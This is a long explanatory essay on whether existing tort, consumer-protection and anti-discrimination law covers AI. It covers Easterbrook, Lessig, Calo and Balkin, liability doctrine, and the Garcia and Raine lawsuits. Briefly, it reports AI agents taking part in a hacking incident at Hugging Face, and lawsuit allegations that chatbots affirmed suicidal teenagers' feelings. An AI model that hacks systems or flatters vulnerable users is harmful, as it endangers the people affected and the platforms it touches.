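# AI exceptionalism: does existing law already cover artificial intelligence?

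## The argument and its origin in the "law of the horse" dispute

AI exceptionalism is the view that artificial intelligence differs enough from earlier technologies to need its own laws or legal institutions. Hardly anyone claims the label, which comes mostly from critics who hold that tort, consumer protection and anti-discrimination law already govern what people and companies do with AI. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) describes two sides in American policy. Some people want entirely new laws and institutions, in some cases including a dedicated AI agency, while others would adapt existing law. Supporters of adaptation can point out that regulators applied employment, credit, housing and public benefits rules to predictive software for years before ChatGPT.

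Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, uses the related phrase "technological exceptionalism" for the belief that a new technology is so disruptive that only an entirely new legal framework will do. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, add that people also treat AI as special in order to excuse it. Their definition covers liability waivers and deferred accountability as well as special governance. They cite the July 2026 hacking incident at Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, which involved AI agents that OpenAI had developed. They argue that calling the agents "rogue" presented a company's security failures as quirks of machine behaviour, when familiar doctrines of corporate responsibility and product safety were available. So a person can reject AI exceptionalism because they distrust regulators or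 because they distrust AI companies, and these critics may share little beyond their confidence in ordinary law.

In this dispute, general law means law that applies whatever tool a person uses, mainly tort, consumer protection and anti-discrimination law. A dedicated AI law is a statute or regulation whose duties arise because a system is AI. Tort law lets a person who suffers wrongful harm sue for compensation. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, so a patient suing over diagnostic software that missed a tumour would have to show that the developer or the hospital was careless. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness; AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* gives the use of dynamite as a standard case. Products liability holds makers and sellers responsible for defective products. Liability often requires foreseeability, meaning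 that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred. Ex ante rules impose duties before harm occurs, such as testing or disclosure, while ex post rules impose consequences afterwards, such as damages.

### Three premises

Critics of AI exceptionalism seldom set out their argument in steps, but it rests on three claims:

1. *Unity*: general legal principles teach more than rules grouped by technology.
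2. *Coverage*: general law already reaches the harms that AI causes.
3. *Restraint*: lawmakers who write special rules early will probably get them wrong.

A legal category is useful if the cases in it share some legal problem, and critics doubt that the cases grouped under "AI" do. Luccioni and LaCroix observe that South Korea and Kazakhstan define AI by its imitation of human cognitive functions, while European and American definitions stress autonomy. They conclude that if the term names no unified class of technologies, policy aimed at "AI" must fail. That conclusion is too strong, since legislatures govern loose categories such as "vehicle" and "drug" well enough. But legislators who use a loose category must explain what its members have in common.

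In late 2025 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a typical case that existing law covers AI. It argued that generally applicable laws address a harm or a bad actor, whatever the technology, so they still apply when the technology changes. For example, courts used existing rules of professional conduct to sanction lawyers who filed briefs containing cases that a chatbot had invented. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues from history that the tort system adapted to industrial machinery, the car and the internet without being replaced, and that there is no evidence that it cannot adapt again. Industrial machinery is an awkward example, because the industrial revolution also led to workers' compensation, which legislatures created by statute and which took most workplace injuries out of the negligence system.

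The argument for restraint is about lawmakers' competence to regulate AI. In October 2025, the International Center for Law & Economics warned of "targeting errors", meaning rules broad enough to forbid useful applications but too narrow to catch the actual harms. It added that compliance costs weigh most on small firms. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) bases a full theory of legal restraint on this concern about competence.

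The argument assumes that general law already covers AI and that legislatures should hold off on special rules. Either premise could be wrong even if the other is right, and the case for restraint matters most where general law has a gap. A critic who favors restraint can admit the gap and still prefer it to a bad statute. Someone who thinks legislatures can write decent early rules needs only a modest gap to justify a new statute.

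### "Applies" and "is enough"

Much of the public argument shifts between two claims: that existing law applies to AI, and that existing law is enough. On April 25, 2023, four American enforcement agencies made the first, narrower claim. EPIC's *Key U.S. Enforcement Agencies Commit to Enforcement of Existing Laws* (2023) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission declared that "existing legal authorities apply to the use of automated systems". Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

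The Center for Data Innovation replied in ITIF's *US Law Enforcement Agencies Should Not Disproportionately Focus Their Authorities on AI* (2023). Its analyst Hodan Omaar said the agencies were right that they did not need new civil rights and non-discrimination laws for AI, because they could apply existing ones. But the agencies committed themselves to much less in the words quoted. An enforcement agency works with the statutes it has, and it would announce that they apply whether or not it thought them adequate.

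A law applies if one of its rules covers the conduct, but it is enough only if victims can also prove their cases, the sanction deters, and help arrives in time to matter. For example, under the Learned Hand test, a standard American interpretation of negligence, a firm is liable for omitting a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose that a safety measure costs $60,000 and would prevent $100,000 of expected injuries. Omitting it is negligent. But if only half of the injured can prove that the omission caused their injury, the firm expects to pay $50,000 in damages, so it saves $10,000 by leaving the measure out, even though negligence law applies to every injury.

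The numbers are invented, but Herbosch takes the problem of proof seriously, even though he argues against a new liability regime for AI agents. When a system is opaque, a victim may be unable to tell whether careful development would have avoided the harm. Products liability is of limited help. American law imposes strict liability for manufacturing defects, such as a faulty sensor, but courts usually treat bad output from a trained model as a design defect, where liability depends on whether the maker could reasonably have made the product safer. Herbosch would therefore treat flawed training data like a manufacturing defect. He would also borrow the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice, which awards the total harm multiplied by the probability that the defendant caused it. He concludes that negligence and products liability can work "with targeted adjustments", not that they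 are enough as they stand.

Gaps in general law also don't prove that AI needs its own law, because a legislature can amend the general law without mentioning AI. The Cato Institute uses this point to defend a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, noting that the proposals would block laws whose "primary purpose" is to regulate AI but leave states free to pass technology-neutral laws on fraud, privacy or discrimination. It also concedes that existing rules may be too strict for AI, which on its view is a reason to loosen them, and mentions the Department of Transportation's review of rules that may impede autonomous vehicles.

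### Easterbrook's talk

American lawyers had most of this argument about the internet in the 1990s. The organisers of a University of Chicago symposium on the law of cyberspace asked Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge who also taught at the university, to discuss property. In his talk, published as *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996), he told the audience that the law of cyberspace barely existed as a subject.

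Easterbrook began with Gerhard Casper, a former dean of Chicago's law school, who had boasted that it offered no course in "The Law of the Horse". He drew two points from this. The first was that a course joining law to another field should "illuminate the entire law", as law and economics does, and be taught by people who have mastered the other field. The second was that the best way to learn the law of a specialised trade is to study general rules. Many cases deal with horse sales, kicks, racing, licensing, veterinary care and prizes, but a student who read every case about kicks would not understand torts. He thought even a future horse dealer would do better with courses in property, torts and commercial transactions, which cover horse cases alongside cases about "cucumbers, cats, coal, and cribs".

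The kind of book Easterbrook was mocking already existed. Hanover's *A Practical Treatise on the Law of Horses*, published in Cincinnati in 1872, covered sale and warranty, unsoundness and vice, and the responsibility of stable owners, innkeepers, veterinary surgeons and farriers. It was presumably useful to lawyers who represented livery stables. The book doesn't refute Easterbrook's claim, which was about where legal understanding comes from, because a useful collection of cases need not contain any new principle, but it does show that the claim rules out little.

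He also argued that lawyers, himself included, knew too little about computers to lead the way. Whatever they believed about computers was probably false, he said, and what he knew himself would be out of date in five years, if not five months. "The blind are not good trailblazers," he wrote. One of his own predictions illustrates the point. He said China would have to follow the international consensus if it wanted access to the network, but China went on to build a heavily filtered internet of its own.

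Easterbrook argued that lawmakers who had not defined rights clearly even for photocopiers, which everyone understood, had little chance of doing so for computers. American copyright law allows some copying without permission under the fair use doctrine, but it was unclear how far this let researchers copy journal articles. A divided appeals court had just held that copying for research inside a for-profit company went too far. Another court had earlier ruled the other way, and the Supreme Court had split four to four when reviewing that decision. A clearing house asked people to send in 50 cents a page, but almost nobody did, so publishers recovered their money through library subscriptions, some above $2,000 a year. One finance journal charged Goldman Sachs and a law school the same $750.

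He thought cheaper copying might tempt more people to break the law and so justify more prosecutors, but he argued that "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance." Critics of AI exceptionalism can give the same answer to the worry that AI makes fraud or defamation cheap, since fraud that costs less to commit is still fraud.

That sentence is the most useful in the talk but also the most doubtful. A few paragraphs earlier, Easterbrook had traced copyright to Gutenberg, whose movable type made copying cheaper and "gave rise to political demand" for the law. In that case, a fall in cost produced a new body of law. Whether a fall in cost matters depends on how much the old rule relied on the old cost.

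### What the slogan leaves out

Easterbrook's advice was "By and large, nothing," but he was speaking about intellectual property and what law schools should teach. He then made three proposals, at least one of which involved legislation. People who quote his "law of the horse" argument tend to remember only the advice to do nothing.

Easterbrook wanted clearer rules, and he was sympathetic to a federal working group's proposal to amend the Copyright Act so that electronic transmission counted as distribution, a right belonging to the copyright owner. He drew on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if rights are clear and bargaining is easy, people will trade them to whoever values them most. Easterbrook reasoned that lawmakers who do not know the best arrangement should choose a starting point that private bargains can easily reverse. This favored giving the right to authors, who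 can give it away, because thousands of scattered users could not easily sell it back.

Easterbrook also wanted new property rights. Domain names went to whoever asked first, so clinton96.org led to a satire of the president's campaign. He suggested auctions and a resale market for them. Finally, he wanted new bargaining institutions. Each digital file might carry its own terms for copying and payment, drawn from perhaps twenty standard sets, and computers would negotiate and pay automatically.

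The unifying idea of this programme is that law should make private arrangements possible. Easterbrook was willing to see rules made or changed for cyberspace where that would help, which goes well beyond leaving the common law alone. Someone who cites his restraint as an argument against every AI statute overlooks these proposals.

Easterbrook credits the phrase "law of the horse" to Karl Llewellyn, the scholar behind the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute for American commercial transactions. In articles published in 1939, Llewellyn used it for the rules governing one-off deals between amateurs, which he contrasted with the rules for trade between merchants. He complained that the law held professionals to rules made for amateurs. Although the phrase became a slogan against specialised law, Llewellyn used it to argue that one class of transactions deserved its own rules.

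Legislatures, meanwhile, did some of both. *Unsettled Law* (2024) notes that courts went on applying traditional tort, contract and intellectual property law to the internet, while Congress added statutes such as the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. (It also lists two computer statutes that date from 1986, a decade before the talk.)

### Lessig's reply

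Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who attended, summed up Easterbrook's welcome to the participants as "Go home". In the introduction to his published reply, *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999), he accepts Casper's standard that courses should illuminate the entire law. He says he is not defending horse law, but argues that cyberspace in particular meets that standard.

Lessig begins by arguing that four things regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the built or natural world as people find it. Law can act on a person directly or through the other three. A government that wants less smoking can ban it, pay for advertisements that change norms, tax cigarettes, or limit the nicotine in them. In cyberspace the architecture is code, the software and hardware that determine what a user can do. Code is unusually easy to change, and the people who write it can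 do so for their own purposes or because a government orders them to.

His main example is pornography and children. In a shop, law and custom keep most children from buying it, but both depend on the seller being able to see that a customer is a child. A disguise is expensive and rarely works. In the 1990s, a website received identical requests from adults and children. A rule against supplying minors could apply there word for word and achieve almost nothing, because the seller could not tell which customers were minors. Congress passed two laws to address the problem. The Supreme Court struck down the relevant part of the first, the Communications Decency Act, in 1997, and a court had blocked the second, the Child Online Protection Act, by early 1999.

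Lessig proposed a change to the code instead. The law would require browser makers to offer a "kids-mode", which parents could lock with a password and which would signal to websites only that the user was a minor. Sites that received the signal would have to block material harmful to minors and collect only the data needed to handle the request. Two companies made 90 percent of browsers, so the requirement would be easy to impose. Enforcement would be easy too, because the FBI could send out a program with kids-mode switched on and see which sites let it in. Adults would not have to identify themselves.

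He then compared this with a scheme that solves the same problem by giving adults digital certificates. Both designs keep children out, but a certificate that proves age could also prove name, sex, citizenship or residence, and a government could use it to control much else. Code can also hide who made a choice, because users tend to see limits in software as natural rather than chosen. Lessig's offline example was *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), a case about a government rule that barred doctors in the family planning programmes it funded from discussing abortion. Many patients would have taken the government's message for their doctor's own judgement.

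Here Lessig attacks unity. Studying one technology raises questions about overbroad and hidden regulation that apply throughout the law, as Casper had demanded. A defender of Easterbrook could answer that anyone could study nicotine limits and *Rust* without studying cyberspace, and Lessig admits that the difference is one of degree. He replies that physical architecture changes so slowly that lawyers had overlooked it as a regulator. That seems right as intellectual history, though it makes cyberspace more a good way to learn about law than a separate body of law.

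The reply also weakens the claim about cost. Lessig notes that criminal codes have special provisions for the theft of cars and planes but none for the theft of skyscrapers, because skyscrapers can't be moved. The substance of the law therefore already depends partly on how hard a thing is to steal.

The two men disagree outright about bargaining. Easterbrook hoped for self-enforcing files, which closely resemble the "trusted systems" that Mark Stefik of Xerox PARC was then designing to let owners meter every reading of a text. He thought of the terms built into such files as product features, like the size of a computer's disk, that buyers pay more or less for. Lessig objected that courts can refuse to enforce a contract on grounds of public policy, and that copyright law leaves room for fair use, but software can enforce an owner's terms without either limit. He thought private bargaining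 through software could therefore undo a balance that general law had struck.

Lessig's reply barely weakens the case for restraint. He himself found serious faults in the early internet statutes he surveyed: the Communications Decency Act covered too much speech, its successor put the burden on adults, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act made it a crime to break a digital lock even for a use that copyright law allows. He did see drawbacks to waiting, and argued that privacy would go unprotected online unless government changed the incentives of companies that collected data for free. But those drawbacks give no reason to expect the next early statute to be better.

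### The horse and the zebra

Jennifer Huddleston, a senior fellow at the Cato Institute, applies Easterbrook's argument to AI and free speech in *Is AI a Horse or a Zebra* (2025). She argues that most worries about AI and speech repeat the debates of the 1990s and that existing frameworks can and should resolve them. Sunstein had reached a similar view of the doctrine in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024), calling much of free speech law on AI "the law of the horse", by which he meant established principles in a new setting. He still listed unsettled questions, including whether an AI as such has constitutional rights.

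Huddleston leaves room for specialised law in two situations. The first is where existing frameworks prevent citizens from fully using AI to express themselves. This exception would protect AI users from old rules. The second is where AI raises "truly novel questions". Applying this exception requires a way to distinguish novel questions from old ones whose costs have changed, which Easterbrook never supplied. The legal scholar Ryan Calo has offered a test, under which a technology is exceptional if bringing it into general use requires systematic change to law or legal institutions.

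## Ryan Calo's test for an exceptional technology

The test comes from Calo's *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015). Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thought that the arguments over internet law had largely settled into familiar positions and that robots would start new ones. He defined a robot as an artificial system that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on its surroundings, each to some degree. Software can meet this definition. He imagined a program that projects a walking figure into a room, responds to visitors and orders takeaway food on a line of credit, and he thought it would be arbitrary to deny that it acts. The article is therefore relevant to AI agents that have no body, although Calo expected the hardest cases to involve physical injury.

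### A scale of exceptionalism

On the weakest view Calo considered, a technology is exceptional if legislators think it needs new statutes. Robots already met this standard when he wrote, because dozens of American states had laws about drones, driverless cars and similar machines. AI meets it now, but the standard is so low that passenger lifts do too. Calo mentions a New York law that still required a seat for the lift operator.

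David Johnson and David Post took the strong view, arguing in 1996 that the internet was best understood as a separate sovereign, answerable to no existing state. Post called people at the other extreme, such as Easterbrook, "unexceptionalists"; they see almost no meaningful legal difference between the internet and any other technology. Calo placed Lessig between the two extremes, because Lessig applied old principles to the internet but found that it exposed latent ambiguities in them.

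Calo called his view moderate. He wrote that a technology is exceptional when it cannot enter mainstream use without "a systematic change to the law or legal institutions". The purpose of the change is to preserve the current balance of values or, where that is impossible, to replace it. A technology that requires only a few small amendments is not exceptional, but an exceptional technology need not break down the rule of law or produce wholly new doctrines.

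Calo's three precedents show the scale of change he has in mind. Negligence existed before the railways, but the railways arguably helped make it the usual measure of liability. The need to organise vaccination nationally helped a modest Marine Hospital Service grow into the federal health agencies. (Calo is imprecise about this history. He says that a federal health department predated the smallpox vaccine, but a few pages later he says that vaccines sowed the seeds of that department.) Radio led Congress to create the Federal Radio Commission, which became the Federal Communications Commission.

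The railway example suggests that a technology can meet Calo's test without needing its own law. Negligence is general law that covers a collision between two carts as well as a derailment. If railways were exceptional because they led courts to apply negligence more widely, AI could likewise be exceptional and lead only to better general law, without an AI statute. Many critics of AI exceptionalism would be content with that outcome.

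The phrase about values is harder to apply. A legal change can meet the test whether it keeps the existing balance of values or replaces it, so almost any large reform would fit. Calo also doesn't say whose account of the balance to use.

### Three qualities of robots

Calo expected robots to meet his definition because three qualities set them apart from earlier technologies. The first, embodiment, lets data do physical harm. Hardly anyone would sue Microsoft because Word froze and destroyed a manuscript, and American courts discouraged such suits by limiting claims for purely economic loss. Those limits don't apply to physical injuries, so robot makers could not count on the leniency that courts had shown software companies.

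Emergence is useful behaviour that nobody can predict. For example, the razor company Gillette reportedly fed design parameters into a program called the Creativity Machine and got back a patentable toothbrush innovation. Calo preferred the word "emergence" to "autonomy", which suggests that a machine has intentions.

Social valence is people's tendency to react to robots as if they were living agents. In Iraq, a bomb disposal soldier ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a disabled robot. American tort law may compensate someone hurt while rescuing a person, but not while rescuing a possession or a pet. Calo wondered whether courts could maintain that distinction once people form deep and predictable attachments to machines.

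### Three changes that might follow

The most radical of Calo's three candidates for systematic change was in criminal law, where most offences require *mens rea*, a guilty state of mind such as intent or knowledge. American law reserves strict criminal liability, which drops this requirement, mainly for minor infractions, such as traffic offences, and a few especially sensitive crimes, such as sex with a minor. An owner who sends a robot to deliver a parcel neither intends nor expects it to injure a bystander. Calo suggested making it a misdemeanour to deploy a technology that is physically capable of a specific harm, if that harm then occurs. The new offence would acknowledge the victim's injury and discourage people from using dangerous machines without good reason. But existing values include a reluctance to punish the blameless, so the offence is hard to present as a way of preserving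 those values.

Calo thought that foreseeability might have to matter less in tort law. Even strict liability usually depends on it, so a victim whose injury no one could have foreseen could still lose. The problem gets harder when systems interact. As early warnings, Calo cited an Amazon pricing contest that pushed the listed price of a book to $23.6 million and the 2010 "flash crash" in American share prices. In both cases, programs responded unpredictably to one another. He suggested more use of risk management, as in environmental and financial regulation, where lawmakers choose defaults and liability rules that keep risk tolerable.

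The third candidate was a federal robotics commission, which Calo had proposed in 2014 in Brookings' *The case for a federal robotics commission* because he thought existing agencies lacked expertise. When Toyota drivers complained of sudden acceleration, the road safety regulator could not judge the software and turned to NASA engineers, who cleared the software in 2011. That year Nevada passed the first driverless car law, but its definition was so wide that it covered features of cars already on sale, and the state had to repeal it and start again.

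The commission would advise courts, states and other agencies without making rules, "at least not in any initial incarnation". Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* cited bureaucratic precedents as reasons to doubt that it would stay advisory. Calo took Nevada's mistake as a reason to give lawmakers better advice, but it is equally an argument against special rules, since legislators wrote one early and got it wrong.

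### Which premise carries the weight

The legal philosopher John Danaher, writing in 2014 for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, restated Calo's reasoning as a short argument:

1. A technology calls for moderate exceptionalism if its mainstream use would force systemic legal change in order to preserve or displace an existing balance of values.
2. Mainstream use of robots would force such change.
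3. Therefore, robots call for moderate exceptionalism.

The first premise is Calo's definition, so the argument depends on the second. Danaher found six supports for it. Robots may need a legal category between person and object. Strict liability may spread, legislators may create a new criminal offence, foreseeability may play a smaller role, and the law may put more weight on reducing risk. A new regulatory body may also be needed.

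Danaher was inclined to agree with Calo but noticed that most of the examples concern "liability gaps", in which a robot injures someone and nobody is liable. He added accountability gaps, in which people in power leave their decisions to machines, and retribution gaps, in which the public wants someone to blame but no person is culpable enough.

The six supports are weaker together than they look. Four of them respond largely to one problem, emergence, and a legislature that adopted one of those responses might not need the other three. Each support also describes something that *may* happen, which is weaker than the premise about what robots *would* force.

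Tort law has always left some losses with the victim, because it also protects people from paying for harm they could not have anticipated. If a robot causes a truly unforeseeable injury and the victim gets nothing, the result is consistent with that existing balance and does not show a gap in the law. The idea of a gap becomes plausible if such injuries become common, because the same rule would then leave many more people uncompensated. This is an empirical claim about scale, for which Calo had examples but no figures.

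### Balkin's objection

Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, admired Calo's article but rejected its talk of "essential qualities". In *The Path of Robotics Law* (Balkin, 2015), he argued that which features of a technology matter to lawyers depends on how people use it and on existing law. In 1991 the internet's essential features might have seemed to be anonymity and indifference to borders. By 1999 people worried about filtering and surveillance, and by 2008 the most prominent feature seemed to be how easily the internet let people organise.

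Balkin made the same point about robots. Physical injury stands out because judges and Congress had already limited liability for other kinds of digital harm. Emergence matters to lawyers because existing doctrine is hard to apply to it, and clever algorithms are only one of its causes. Many people also write, modify and update the layers of a system, so a victim may be unable to trace the harm to any one of them. Balkin expected people to exploit this by claiming credit for whatever their machines created but emphasizing the machines' unpredictability when they did damage.

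Balkin proposed the "substitution effect" in place of social valence. People let robots and AI agents stand in for humans or animals, but only in some ways and for some purposes. A government may prefer robot soldiers because they have no families and don't come home in body bags. A court might treat AI art as a "work for hire", the copyright category for work that employees produce, because this would disturb copyright law least, even if the judge doesn't believe the software was an employee. Balkin called these substitutions unstable and often opportunistic, since people drop them when they are no longer convenient.

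Balkin's argument partly supports critics of AI exceptionalism. If a technology's important features change as people use it, a statute that defines AI by its present features will probably become outdated, which is an argument for restraint. But Balkin did not think existing law was enough. He expected AI injuries to strain the concept of foreseeability, and he thought substitution would cause problems in many areas of law for a very long time. He also worried that liability without fault, the traditional solution, might stifle innovation.

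His objection does not refute Calo's definition either. Whether a technology requires systematic legal change has always depended on both the technology and the law, so Calo could drop the word "essential" and keep the test.

### One bad purchase

Suppose a wholesaler gives a software agent access to its bank account and tells it to keep the warehouse stocked. A supplier uses another agent to set prices. Overnight, the agents' responses to each other drive up the price, and the wholesaler pays $300,000 for goods worth $20,000, a result nobody intended or predicted.

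Ordinary adaptation could resolve most of the dispute. A court might hold the wholesaler to the purchase because it gave the agent the power to buy, or release it because the supplier should have noticed an absurd price. Either ruling would extend a familiar idea from contract law to new facts. Lawmakers could also settle the matter with a modest amendment. Calo reports that the body responsible for the Uniform Commercial Code added a passage on "electronic agents" in 2003, then withdrew it in 2011 because states and industry opposed it.

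Foreseeability may also cause less trouble than Calo feared. Usually only the kind of harm must be foreseeable, not each step that led to it, and a careful person would foresee that an automated buyer with no spending limit might overpay.

One of Calo's own examples works the same way. The artist Darius Kazemi designed a bot that buys random things on Amazon, and Calo asked what would happen if it bought Nazi memorabilia in France, where the sale might be illegal. Kazemi could not have predicted that specific purchase, but anyone who sets a machine to buy at random can foresee that it may buy something unlawful. Criminal law is harder to apply because many statutes require intent, and a person can foresee a risk without intending the result.

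The single absurd order in the wholesaler's case doesn't show that the law needs systematic change. The case would point to such a change if the same legal assumption failed in several fields. That possibility is also Calo's reason for studying a technology as a whole. Suppose such losses became routine, and judges in contract, tort and criminal cases kept finding that no person had the knowledge or control their rules require. Legislators might then require every business that deploys an agent to carry insurance, or to pay for the agent's damage whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. That would replace foreseeability as a way of allocating losses, whereas the court rulings above only interpret it.

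### Calo's later views

In later remarks, Calo treats AI less as a single thing. In *Interrogatory Answers for Ryan Calo* (Calo, 2018), written for a California oversight commission, he called AI an umbrella term with no consensus definition. Stanford CIS's *Can Government Keep Up with Artificial Intelligence?* quotes him as saying that "there is no possible way to have some omnibus AI law". He prefers to look at how technology reshapes human experience and ask which legal assumptions no longer hold as a result, which fits his 2015 test fairly well.

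In an October 2025 interview, *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology* (Hendrix, 2025), Calo compares technology in general with other social facts, such as religion and race, and says that the only exceptionalism he embraces concerns "the perception of its difference and not its actual difference". This remark does not withdraw his 2015 test, which compares one technology with others.

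Calo has since changed his method. His book *Law and Technology* (2025) asks scholars to define a technology, envision its effects on people, analyse its effects on law and choose an intervention. According to Wu's *Book review* (2026), the third step requires scholars to state a normative baseline. They may want to restore the position before the technology arrived, advance an existing goal such as efficiency, or argue for a new status quo. This fixes much of the weakness in the old phrase "balance of values", because readers can at least see which balance the scholar means.

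Calo also now puts more emphasis on what is contingent about a technology, which brings him closer to Balkin. He told Hendrix that Nevada's legislators went wrong by basing their law entirely on the car Google had brought them.

Calo thinks an omnibus AI law is impossible, but he does not side with the critics and seems to welcome many smaller laws. In UW News' *Ryan Calo, law professor and interdisciplinary researcher, talks about his new book* (2026), he says that almost no regulation hinders AI innovation, and he defends the states' freedom to experiment with AI laws against federal attempts to stop them from doing so. He also wants first-rate expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers.

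### Starting from legal uncertainty

Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard's textbook *Technology Law* (Crootof and Ard, 2025) starts from legal uncertainties rather than a search for exceptional technologies. They think all technologies raise such uncertainties, even if lawyers resolve some of them at once. For example, it is obvious that the latest Honda Civic should obey the same speed limits as last year's model, partly because safety standards, traffic enforcement and products liability already apply to cars. Scholars who study only the hardest new technologies miss how often existing law is adequate for new technology.

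Crootof and Ard distinguish uncertainty about application (whether and how existing law covers something), norms (what the law should do) and institutions (who has the authority and competence to decide). People often talk past each other because they are uncertain about different things. For example, one person may ask whether gig workers count as employees under the law as written, while another asks whether classifying them as contractors makes the labour market less fair. Similarly, someone who argues that existing law covers AI may have answered only the question of application.

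Once lawyers know what is uncertain, they choose between a permissive and a precautionary approach. Then they decide whether to stretch existing law, make new law or reassess the whole regulatory regime. The last option sounds a lot like Calo's systematic change, so a sceptic could say that this process still lets in exceptionalism. Exceptionalism would then be a conclusion about a legal problem, reached at the end of the process, and lawyers can justify a new rule without it.

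Crootof, for example, considered car companies that could repossess a car by making it drive itself away after a missed payment. Judges could interpret repossession law in light of its aim of protecting public safety. But she found that the practice also threatened interests that the law had left implicit, such as some measure of due process and the chance to deal with a human being. She concluded that legislators should write those protections into law in advance, and she did not have to decide first whether self-driving cars were exceptional.

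## How far existing law reaches AI harms

The premise that general law already covers the harms AI causes is the easiest to check. People have now sued over AI under tort, consumer protection and anti-discrimination law, and judges have often agreed that these laws apply. They have decided much less about whether plaintiffs can win under them.

### Negligence and the missing proof

Herbosch, who thinks tort law can handle AI agents after some adjustment, would put most liability on developers for economic reasons. They choose the training data, design and safeguards, so they can usually prevent an accident at the lowest cost, and they can spread the expense through their prices. He thinks users who understand a risk should carry some liability too, such as a doctor who knows a tool's error rate and still relies on its output alone to treat a patient.

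Suppose the maker of a diagnostic agent skips $250,000 of testing, and the agent misses tumours in ten patients, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm. Testing would have prevented the harm to four of them, but nobody can tell which four. Skipping it was negligent under the Learned Hand test, because the testing would have cost less than the $400,000 of harm the maker could have expected it to prevent.

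Even so, each patient can show only a 40 percent probability that the omission hurt them. American civil courts ordinarily require proof that causation is more likely than not, so all ten lose, and the maker keeps the $250,000 it saved by not testing. Under the "loss of chance" rule, each patient would receive 40 percent of $100,000. The maker would pay $400,000 in all, more than testing would have cost.

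| Patients whom testing would have saved | Harm the omission caused | Damages, ordinary rule | Damages, loss of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| 6 of 10 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |

The second row shows that the ordinary rule can also make a developer pay too much.

A figure like the 40 percent is harder to establish for an AI agent than in medicine, where it can come from survival statistics. Someone would have to know how often the agent fails with and without the omitted step, and the developer holds most of that information. American courts have also largely limited the rule to medical malpractice, and some states reject it even there, so applying it to software would be a real change in the law.

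### Why bad training is usually a design defect

A victim can also sue over the product, but strict liability for manufacturing defects seldom helps when the harm comes from bad output. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, like a cracked sensor in one car out of thousands, while a design defect is present in every unit. Most bad output comes from training, which is the same for every copy of a model, so the flaw looks like a design defect. For design defects, courts usually weigh the product's risks against its usefulness, which is close to asking whether the maker was negligent.

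Herbosch would treat poor training data like a faulty part. Outsiders can rarely detect it, and he thinks developers have too little reason to invest in safety without strict liability. The comparison works well if a developer specified accurately labelled scans but trained on mislabelled ones, because the product departed from its specification. If the developer used exactly the data it meant to use, there was no such departure, and strict liability would apply to the design itself. That would be a bigger reform than the "targeted adjustments" he describes.

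He also wants society to bear part of the risk, because early users don't pay for the benefits that later versions bring. This is in tension with stricter liability, and he doesn't say how to balance the two. His conclusion covers only present-day agents. He expects that for more capable ones, the law may need to address the agent's own behaviour as well as the people behind it.

### Garcia and Raine

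In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Products liability law developed around physical goods, so one early question was whether an app is a product. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment.

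Conway reached that result without an AI statute, which supports the coverage premise. But she decided only that the allegations were sufficient for the case to proceed. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The agreement "in principle" covered several suits over harm to teenagers, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. No jury considered whether the app was defective or caused the death.

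The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. The family alleges that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. They are making a classic design-defect argument, that the maker already had a safer design.

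OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In a filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts years before he first used it. Loss of chance would be hard to apply here because nobody has a percentage by which to multiply damages for a single teenager's decision, as they would with ten patients and a known error rate.

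In February 2026, a judge combined *Raine* with eleven other ChatGPT cases and paused them all. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported combining the cases and Raine's father opposed it. The families who asked for it blame design features such as persistent memory, human-like mannerisms and a tendency to affirm whatever users feel, and say OpenAI failed to warn of the risks. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July and that lawyers expected 50 or more. In August, a year after the Raines sued, the court was still approving a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

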